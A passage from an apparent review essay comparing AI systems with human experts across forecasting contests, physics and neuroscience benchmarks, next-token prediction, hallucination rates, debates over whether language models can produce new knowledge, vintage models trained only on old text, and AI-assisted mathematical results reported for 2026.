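where each *p* is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave an event 60% and the professionals gave it 70%, the bots score −15.4 if it happens and +28.8 if it doesn't. The formula is the professionals' cross-entropy loss minus the bots', multiplied by 100, so the contest scores forecasts much as training scores a model's predictions of the next word. The last column below converts each season's average into a probability.

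| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? | If the professionals gave the outcome 50%, the bots gave it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 45% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No | 46% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 42% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 49.9% |

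*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a *p*-value of 0.935 for the latest gap. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The result is a statistical tie, but it does not prove that the teams are equal. After the spring contest, for example, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots could still have been about five points worse.

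The scoring rule also matters. In spring, the professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, so they would have clearly won a contest that only counted wins, but the bots tended to win by larger margins.

Individual professionals still outperform individual bots. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine of the ten in spring. Since the teams were nearly level in both seasons, the bots seem to have gained more from pooling than the professionals did, perhaps because the bots' errors were more scattered. But adding more bots to a team did not always help. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, presumably because so many of them were weak.

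The Metaculus Cup compares individuals instead of teams. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI system won it for the first time in September 2026, finishing ahead of every human entrant. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that each Cup has only about fifty questions and involves a lot of luck. People had taken the top two places in the spring Cup. In de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies calls such results closer to exhibitions than to stringent head-to-head tests.

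### What the bots were drawing on

De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He still thinks their judgment is generally worse than people's, because they lack the sense people get from living of how things tend to go. But he now believes judgment matters less than he had thought. People often rely on it because proper research would take too long, whereas an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, his company's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's PDFs. If he is right, much of the bots' recent success comes from reading the relevant documents rather than from knowing more about the world beforehand.

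The software around a model also affects how well it forecasts. The winner of the spring bot tournament ran several research processes at once and combined the results of repeated runs. To compare the models themselves, Metaculus gives a large set of its own bots the same prompt, which includes a summary of recent news and a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. In spring, for the first time, none of these bots reached the top ten. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems.

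The fixed prompt separates the model's contribution from the software's, but it doesn't separate what the model learned in training from what it read in the news that morning. Doing so would require running the same bots on the same questions without any news. The human results aren't purely human either, since, according to de Neufville, top forecasters already use AI to find information.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In July 2026 its organisers announced, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters. The comparison uses the superforecasters' median forecast, so it measures AI systems against a pooled group rather than one person. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the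 comparison also has to allow for differences in difficulty between old and new questions.

On questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench also tells the forecasters the current market price, which reflects the beliefs of many people with money at stake, so a system could do well by repeating it. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous critique, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median was one of the two that came closest to doing so. So on these questions, neither the AI systems nor the superforecasters have been shown to outperform the larger crowd of people in the market.

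Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects instead that some questions ForecastBench classes as market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, could just as well come from a standard data series. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the outcome, but readers can easily check the objection against the examples.

These contests consist mostly of questions about whether an event will happen. Alexander wants to know how well the bots' success carries over to conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory in the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash. Answers to such questions would reveal more about whether a system represents causes and effects, but they are hard to score because we can't observe what would have happened if the condition had turned out differently.

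### Physics calculations with unpublished answers

Exam questions usually have answers that somebody has already published. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *TheoPhysEval* by asking theoretical physicists for the hardest problems they could supply whose solutions weren't public. They collected 50 problems, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes, with numerical answers that a model can't easily guess. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their own papers and changed the conditions, which is also how some supervisors introduce new graduate students to research.

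The researchers ran five AI agents, meaning models with tools for writing and running programs. Each agent attempted every problem once with web search and once without.

| Model | Correct with web search, out of 50 | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The human standard for each problem is the expert who set it. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and that no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. These estimates are informed judgments rather than measurements, because the experts didn't sit the whole test. GPT-6 Astra's answers cost less than $3 per problem on average.

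A test marked against an expert's answers normally can't show that a model is better than the expert, because any disagreement counts against the model. One test of GPT-6 Astra did so by accident. The researchers first marked several of the model's correct answers as wrong, and then the experts who had set those problems found subtle errors in their own solutions. On those problems, the model had calculated more accurately than specialists working on subjects they had chosen themselves. Any errors shared by the model and the expert would have gone unnoticed.

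The two columns show that web search made little difference. With only one run per agent, even GPT-6 Astra's gain of three problems could be chance. Some problems depend on formulas and notation from particular papers that a person would have to look up. Models solved such problems offline, so the researchers conclude that the models had memorised large parts of the physics literature. Breadth of reading therefore explains a good deal, especially why one system can attempt all 50 problems, but it doesn't explain how the models got the final numbers, which weren't in the papers.

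The researchers couldn't rule out contamination, because some contributors had used AI tools while preparing their solutions, but it is unlikely to account for so many correct answers. Reinforcement learning with checked answers is an obvious possible explanation for the models' skill at this kind of problem, but testing that would require comparing the same models before and after this stage of post-training. The study didn't do this, nor did it test the models without their programming tools, which they could use in both conditions.

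Some of the mistakes look like copying from published work. One problem adapts a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. With web search available, Gemini and GLM used the paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a related paper, although the prompt specified different data. It didn't make that mistake without web search, so finding a relevant paper can make a model's answer worse.

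*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a related benchmark, tests this weakness more directly. Five models had to derive published results in 63 problems and work out what would follow under different theoretical conditions in another 43. Scores ranged from 49% to 68% on the published results and, without tools, from 19% to 74% on the altered problems. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but a weak model seems to lose much more than a strong one when it can't follow a published derivation. With tools, four of the five models completed more of the altered problems, though conceptual errors remained.

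### Predicting the next word

People can also try predicting the next token, the task that language models train on. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) describes two experiments in which people and models did this with text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. One measured how often people's first guesses were right. The other estimated perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. In the earlier example "Frost killed apples", the average loss was 1.46, so the perplexity was about 4.3, as if the model had been choosing among 4.3 equally likely words.

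People did worse on both measures than even small models such as GPT-2-large, which was then three years old. The models were compared with ordinary participants because nobody is an expert at predicting the next word. The participants had hardly practised the task, while the models had been trained on billions of words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have done better partly because they store more general knowledge than a person does, and that a good next-word predictor may still be bad at planning.

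The result is useful mainly as evidence about the training task. People write fluently but are poor at predicting one another's writing, which supports Yudkowsky's argument that predicting text can be harder than producing it.

GPT-2 predicted web text better than people did, but this did not give it a similar advantage in the subjects people write about. For example, a GPT-2 model gave no useful advice to the woman chased by a bear.

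### Predicting the results of neuroscience experiments

Luo and colleagues (2024) turned the same skill into a test of scientific judgment in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They built the test, BrainBench, from summaries of papers in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each item pairs a real summary with a copy in which the researchers changed the result, and the task is to pick the real one. Human experts read both versions and chose one. For the models, the version with the lower perplexity counted as the choice. If one version had a perplexity of 1.459 and the other 2.173, for example, the first was the model's choice.

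The models averaged about 81% and the experts about 63%, where guessing would get 50%. The models beat the average expert, but it is much less clear that they would have beaten the experts as a group. If eleven people each had an independent 63% chance of being right on every item, their majority vote would be right about 82% of the time. Real experts share some mistakes and find some items harder than others, so an actual vote might well have done worse. Still, pooling what individual neuroscientists already know could be enough to produce a lead of this size.

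Further training on neuroscience papers also helped, and the resulting model did better than the general ones. This design is helpful because it measures the effect of changing a model's training text. The models were also right more often when the gap between the two perplexities was large, so the gap worked as a measure of confidence.

A model might pick the real summary because it saw that summary in training, or because the altered version reads slightly less naturally, much as the wording of an answer on TruthfulQA can reveal whether it is true. A later study, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), does not fully rule out either possibility, but its results make it less likely that models succeed by following a scientist's argument in order from background to result. The researchers trained models on scientific text that ran backwards, and these models also did very well on BrainBench.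 Reversing a text preserves which findings, methods and brain regions occur together, and a model may need little more than that to identify an implausible result.

BrainBench is now mostly of historical interest, since the models in it are several generations old. The models also only had to choose between two results that someone else had written down, which is easier than a scientist's usual task of predicting what an experiment will find.

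### Guessing when they don't know

A high score can conceal how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. A specialist can admit to not knowing, and some models are much less likely to do this than others. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures the difference with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the proportion of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those it declines to answer.

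The rates differ widely between models, which matters to users even when the models' scores are equal. Two models that each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 would get the same mark on an ordinary exam. If one guesses on 60% of the rest and the other on 5%, the first would give 24 wrong answers and the second would give two.

These rates compare models with one another, so they don't show whether a typical model guesses more than a typical person. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so the wide differences between models are more likely to come from post-training than from the breadth of the training text. As with the physics problems, checking this would require testing one model before and after a particular stage of post-training.

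Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing because "I don't know" gets the same zero as a wrong answer. If a wrong answer instead lost as many points as a right one earned, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when its chance of being right was above one half.

The logarithmic rule in the forecasting contests penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If the professionals give an event a 50% chance, the bots give it 1%, and the event happens, the bots lose 391 points on that question. At the 2026 spring average of −1.25 points per question, they would need more than 300 questions to lose as much.

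## Whether models can reach conclusions no writer had reached

A physicist had already worked out an unpublished answer to each of the physics problems that GPT-6 Astra solved. Some researchers doubt that a language model can reach conclusions that no person has reached. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that models pass on knowledge that people have already justified and cannot produce knowledge themselves.

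The argument uses a distinction from epistemology, the theory of knowledge. A belief has reliabilist justification if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know why the process works. It has reflective justification if the believer can also give reasons for it and judge whether they are good. An engineer who trusts Pythagoras's theorem because every textbook contains it has reliabilist justification. If she has followed a proof, she has reflective justification too. Hila accepts that people take most of what they know on trust, but holds that a society's knowledge grows only because somebody checks the reasons.

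Hila argues that language models increasingly meet the reliabilist standard but not the reflective one, because they have no access to the reasons behind their output, people control the data they learn from, and they cannot weigh evidence. On this account, a model is only as good as its training text. Hila accepts that models can find new patterns and suggest hypotheses, but holds that a hypothesis becomes knowledge only after a person understands and validates it.

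In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) describe a model's answer as a random walk through a graph of tokens, where each step depends on the text so far and nothing steers the walk towards the truth. They list seven differences between models and human judgment, including models' lack of perception, goals and causal reasoning, and argue that making models larger does not remove them. They worry most about what they call "Epistemia", in which people accept a fluent answer and feel that they know something, although nobody has evaluated the answer.

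The random walk describes how a model outputs text, but not how the network calculates the probabilities at each step. A mathematician typing a proof also produces one symbol at a time. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that such a system has no model of the world and no internal difference between true and false continuations. These empirical claims fit poorly with the network that tracked an Othello board and the probe that separated true statements from merely probable ones.

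Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning and agree that a language model does not know things as a person does. But they object to comparing a person who has a body, an education and institutions that catch mistakes with a bare model that lacks its search tools, users and reviewers. People working alone also reason from mere correlations and misjudge how confident they should be. Cabitza and Colombo would instead assess the whole practice in which people use a model. In their example, one doctor simply asks a chatbot. Another uses the same model in a system that shows the relevant passages of a clinical guideline, displays disagreements between sources and requires her to verify each claim before it enters the patient's record. This system makes the claims that reach the record better justified, even though the model itself is no better.

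Part of this dispute is about what "knowing" means, which no discovery can settle. If knowing something requires understanding the reasons for it as a person does, a model could find many theorems without knowing any of them. But the claim that models only transmit what people had already justified can be tested, because it implies that a model will never reach a well-supported conclusion before a person has. A model could disprove this by combining facts that different people had published, inferring a fact that no document states, or forming a new theory.

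### Combining published facts

People can make discoveries just by reading. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson connected two sets of medical papers. One set reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers, tend to have unusually thick blood and platelets that clump together easily. The other reported that fish oil thins the blood and makes platelets less likely to clump. Swanson found no paper that put the two findings together, and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. In a small controlled trial in 1989, DiGiacomo and colleagues found that it helped patients with the primary form of the syndrome tolerate cold, but not those whose symptoms came from another disease.

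Swanson drew a conclusion that nobody had justified before from claims that other people had already justified. A model that did the same would be doing more than transmitting knowledge. The reasoning was short, but it was hard to find the right two subjects to combine, since even 10,000 medical topics can form about 50 million pairs. A model trained on both sets of papers has an obvious advantage here, because hardly any specialist reads both.

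A model that has read two facts may not combine them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews studies in which models answer two simple questions correctly but fail on a question that requires both answers. In some of these failures, the network's internal activity contains the linking fact, but its later layers do not use it.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested an especially simple inference. The prompt gives three people's birth years, pairs each person with someone else born in the same year, and asks when one of the second group was born. When the prompt stated the year directly, every model was right at least 99.1% of the time. When the models had to infer it from the pairing, only transformers with eight billion parameters reached about 50%, and most models did little better than guessing. The models had to answer immediately, and the paper predicts that larger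 ones will do better.

Writing down the intermediate step makes the task much easier, as it did for the model that had to combine facts about the fictional Glimmerhold. A model may therefore fail to make a link like Swanson's while training on the two sets of papers, but make it later when someone asks it to compare them and lets it write out its reasoning. The link is still only a hypothesis until someone tests it in a trial.

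### Inferring a fact that no document states

Swanson's premises were stated in plain English. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn a fact that its training documents only imply. They further trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already a year old, on statements of distance, for example that "City 50337" is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. One distance places the city somewhere on a large circle around Sydney. A second usually narrows this to two points, and a third picks one of them. No document named the city, and every known city in the documents was at least 2,000 kilometres from it, so the model could not just pick a close neighbour.

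After training the model on about 5,000 of these statements for each of five hidden cities, the researchers asked it to name the cities. It gave the right name 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. It could also use what it had inferred, giving a probability of 57% to the right answer when asked which food was common in the hidden city, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the other options. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt instead, which suggests that the model had inferred the cities during training rather than when asked.

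In another task, each training example recorded one toss of a coin. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time, so no single example could reveal the difference. The models often failed to state the bias correctly, but the probabilities they gave to the possible answers identified the right coin for 22 of 24 trained copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4.

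The models also learned simple mathematical functions from pairs of inputs and outputs, and could then write out the definition, even for functions such as *x* + 883 that they had probably rarely seen before. The models did poorly on more complicated functions, and when the training examples mixed two functions without naming either.

These experiments show that a model can infer a fact during training from evidence spread over thousands of documents. They also made the inference easier than it would be in ordinary pretraining, where a few clues may lie among billions of irrelevant pages. The model had already learned about Paris and only had to infer that City 50337 was another name for it. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, so these results probably understate what current models can infer.

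In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) report a later test with mixed results. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots: Pangolin, which answers in German; Albatross, which gives only wrong yes-or-no answers; and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. The training included no examples of the chatbots' replies. They then showed the model a conversation in which replies presented as its own followed one of these patterns, and asked for its name. The model could identify Pangolin but mostly failed on the other two. After seeing Axolotl's replies, it became less likely to give that name. It was better at describing the behaviour than at connecting it with the chatbot described in its training.

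Models can also draw conclusions about themselves. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two experiments by Betley and colleagues. In one, a model trained to write insecure code could report that its code was insecure, although no training example had mentioned this. In the other, a model that learned to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act as if it were living in the nineteenth century. It had apparently inferred what kind of person would use such names, as one would expect if models represent writers.

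### Models trained only on the past

Testing whether a model can devise a new theory is harder, because a modern model has read about all the famous ones. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to act as if its training had ended earlier does not reliably remove its knowledge of later events. A vintage language model avoids much of this problem because it is trained only on text from before a chosen date. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

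In the blog post *Machina Mirabilis*, Michael Hla describes training GPT-1900, an early attempt at such a model. It has 3.3 billion parameters and learned from about 22 billion tokens. When given the observations that led physicists to quantum theory and relativity, it favoured classical explanations, and training on more physics text made this preference stronger. Physicists writing before 1900 explained nearly everything in classical terms, so one would expect this from a model that had learned how they wrote. Later versions had partial successes, but only after training that involved modern models, which had learned the later physics and may have passed on hints.

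*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie-1930, a model trained on English text from before 1931 and the largest vintage model its developers knew of in April 2026. They measured the model's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, defined as its loss on each description in bits, divided by the length of the text. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This confirms that the model has less information about later events. It is weak evidence about whether the model can come up with anything new, because a clever person in 1930 would also have been surprised by most of the headlines of 1960.

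Levine and colleagues also tested whether Talkie, which had never read about digital computers, could learn to program. They showed it a few examples of Python functions and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. All its correct solutions were either one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the most interesting one, Talkie received a function that encoded a message by shifting its letters, and produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests some understanding of how to undo an operation, though the change is much simpler than inventing a programming technique.

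Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a third model, TypewriterLM, on text from 1700 to 1913 and described it in *A Language Model from 1913*. They did not test whether it could make discoveries, but compared vintage models on more basic abilities. In one test, models get a description of a well-known event and have to give the year and some further correct information. Another test consists of easy school science questions, on which guessing gets about 25% right.

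| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Training text, in tokens | Earlier events recalled correctly | Easy science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 5.6% | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 6.2% | 43.3% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 34.5% | 55.8% |

(The recall scores are for versions trained to follow instructions, and the science scores are for base models. TypewriterLM went through its text more than twice.)

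GPT-1900 correctly recalled only about one in eighteen events from before its cutoff, so its failure to anticipate Einstein is very weak evidence about what a stronger model could do. The open model Olmo 3 trained on about 270 times as much text as GPT-1900, and Qwen3-4B, a modern model with four billion parameters, answered 77.4% of the science questions.

Old books and newspapers also make poor training data, because the software that turns scanned pages into text makes errors. *Introducing talkie* includes a page from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in which hardly a line is free of them. In the developers' experiments, models trained on such text benefited only 30% as much as they would have from the same amount of training on copies typed by people. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%.

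*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 866 questions about how English-speaking writers of 1831 to 1930 would have expressed themselves, reasoned and described what they knew. When the test compared the probabilities that open models gave to real and false answers, Talkie did best, ahead of a modern model with 72 billion parameters. When the models had to write their own answers, vintage models did much worse than commercial ones. Talkie has apparently learned a good deal about how people of the period wrote without becoming very capable.

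Leaked modern text can have the opposite effect and make a vintage model look more original than it is. Despite its developers' filters, Talkie learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, along with some facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the war. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their own model, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that libraries had catalogued under the year of their first issue. In their test, the model recalled at most 0.9% of later events, even under the more lenient standard. But a single leaked sentence about light quanta could spoil a test of whether a model can discover them. The failures of vintage models so far could be due to their small size and bad text, and any success would have to be checked carefully for leaks.

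In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) avoided bad scans by testing a much smaller discovery. They trained networks on sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, leaving out every problem that contained the number zero or had it as the answer. The symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of numbers such as 10. None of the networks could then solve problems such as 3 − 3 or 2 + 6 + 0, but they learned quickly from examples. Some networks had first trained on ordinary English text with the arithmetic removed. One of these correctly solved more than 60% of the problems with zero after seeing 64 of them among its 10,000 training examples. Networks without the earlier training on text needed about twice as many examples to do equally well.

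The networks did better when the missing digit came from the middle of the range, such as 4 or 5, perhaps because they could fill the gap between its neighbours, whereas zero is at the edge. The main networks had at most 124 million parameters, but two models with a billion parameters also failed when the researchers gave them new symbols for the digits. Zero was hard for people too. Zeng and colleagues write that more than two thousand years passed between the Babylonians' use of a symbol for an empty place in a number and the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta's definition of zero as a number, in 628.

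Good prediction alone does not seem to produce new theories reliably. For example, the network that learned to predict planetary positions almost perfectly had not learned Newton's law. But the models in these experiments are much weaker than the best current ones, which have produced much stronger results in mathematics.

### The mathematics of 2026

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One such rule turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches or shrinks the space around each point. For this rule the determinant equals 1 everywhere, and another rule of the same kind undoes the first by turning (*u*, *v*) back into (*u* − *v*², *v*). The conjecture was that a rule can be undone by another of the same kind whenever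 its determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere.

By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. To verify it, one calculates the map's Jacobian determinant and then shows that two different inputs give the same output, so no rule can recover the input from the output.

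In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points contains 180 such pairs. Other arrangements contain more, but Erdős expected the largest possible number to grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model proved that it can grow faster than he expected, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

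These results refute the claim that models only transmit what people had already justified. No writer had justified either conclusion, and Erdős had expected the opposite of one of them. Hila could answer that mathematicians still had to validate the results, but the model supplied the argument they validated, so the justification passed from the model to people.

A proof of a positive result is harder to dismiss than a counterexample, which is a single object that someone might find by a clever search without any new ideas. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. That is at least close to forming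 a new theory, although the model was working on a question that people had posed.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, raises a problem for Hila's distinction. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the general approach and found the proof with the company's model Claude. In November 2026 he released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that Lean's community certified it the next day. Nobody could have read the whole proof by then, so for a while mathematicians had excellent reliabilist justification for believing the hypothesis but very little reflective justification. On Hila's definition, they did not yet fully know it. Many people would say that they did know it but did not yet understand why it is true.

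### How a checker supplies new evidence

Mathematics is well suited to reinforcement learning with checked answers, in which training makes the attempts that a program accepts more likely in future.

Suppose that 95% of a model's attempts at a problem repeat a popular mistake and 5% are right. If writers were split the same way, training the model to imitate them would preserve that split. Sampling at a low temperature would make the model give the popular answer every time. Suppose instead that each round of reinforcement learning doubles the odds of an accepted answer, and that only right answers are accepted. The odds of a right answer start at 1 to 19. After five rounds they are 32 to 19, so the model is right 63% of the time, and after ten rounds this rises to 98%. Real training methods are more complicated, but the same principle applies. The number of people who made the mistake affects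 the model's starting odds, but not which answer it ends up giving.

The amount of information in these verdicts depends on how often the model succeeds. If it is right with probability *p*, one verdict supplies on average

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits. That is one bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.29 bits when it succeeds 5% of the time, and nothing when it never succeeds. A checker therefore cannot teach a model to solve a problem that is completely beyond it. The model first needs some ability, most of which comes from human text, and training has to include problems that it sometimes gets right.

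Where the evidence comes from depends on the kind of checker:

- A program that compares a final answer with a known solution relies on somebody having solved the problem already.
- A program that runs a model's code finds out what the code does, which nobody may have known, but people usually wrote the tests.
- A proof checker such as Lean needs no solution at all. It checks whether each step follows from the rules, so it can accept a proof of something that nobody has ever proved.

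A proof adds no information in the classical sense, because its conclusion already follows from the axioms. But a learner with limited time still gains by finding out which of a million possible arguments works, much as AlphaZero gained from playing games whose rules it already had. The proof checker used in training can also help afterward, when a model working on an open problem tries a step, has it rejected and tries another.

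Zeng and colleagues note that companies publish few details about their best mathematical models, so the public does not know how much of the mathematics of 2026 depended on this kind of training. They attribute recent progress largely to reinforcement learning and similar methods, combined with large collections of good training problems. OpenAI showed in 2023 that rewarding each correct step of a solution improved a model's mathematics, and it probably built on this for its first "reasoning" model, o1, in 2024. The developers of two open theorem provers, Goedel-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, have published more details. In their systems, models produce much of their own training material and help supervise the training.

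Something similar plausibly contributed to the discoveries, but there are other possible explanations. The models had read an enormous amount of mathematics, and some of them had help from mathematicians. They may also have made a great many attempts. A method with a 1 in 10,000 chance of working on each try has a 63% chance of working at least once in 10,000 tries. To separate these causes, a company would have to give the same open problems to a model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same tools and number of attempts.

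A proof checker can't determine whether light comes in quanta, because that depends on measurements. Levine and colleagues suggest testing vintage models on ideas that appeared soon after their cutoffs, including Alan Turing's 1936 paper on what machines can compute and Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent. A model with a 1930 cutoff could try to prove Turing's theorem, with a program checking each attempt. To test its helicopter design, somebody would have to build the helicopter, or at least simulate it, and see whether it flew.
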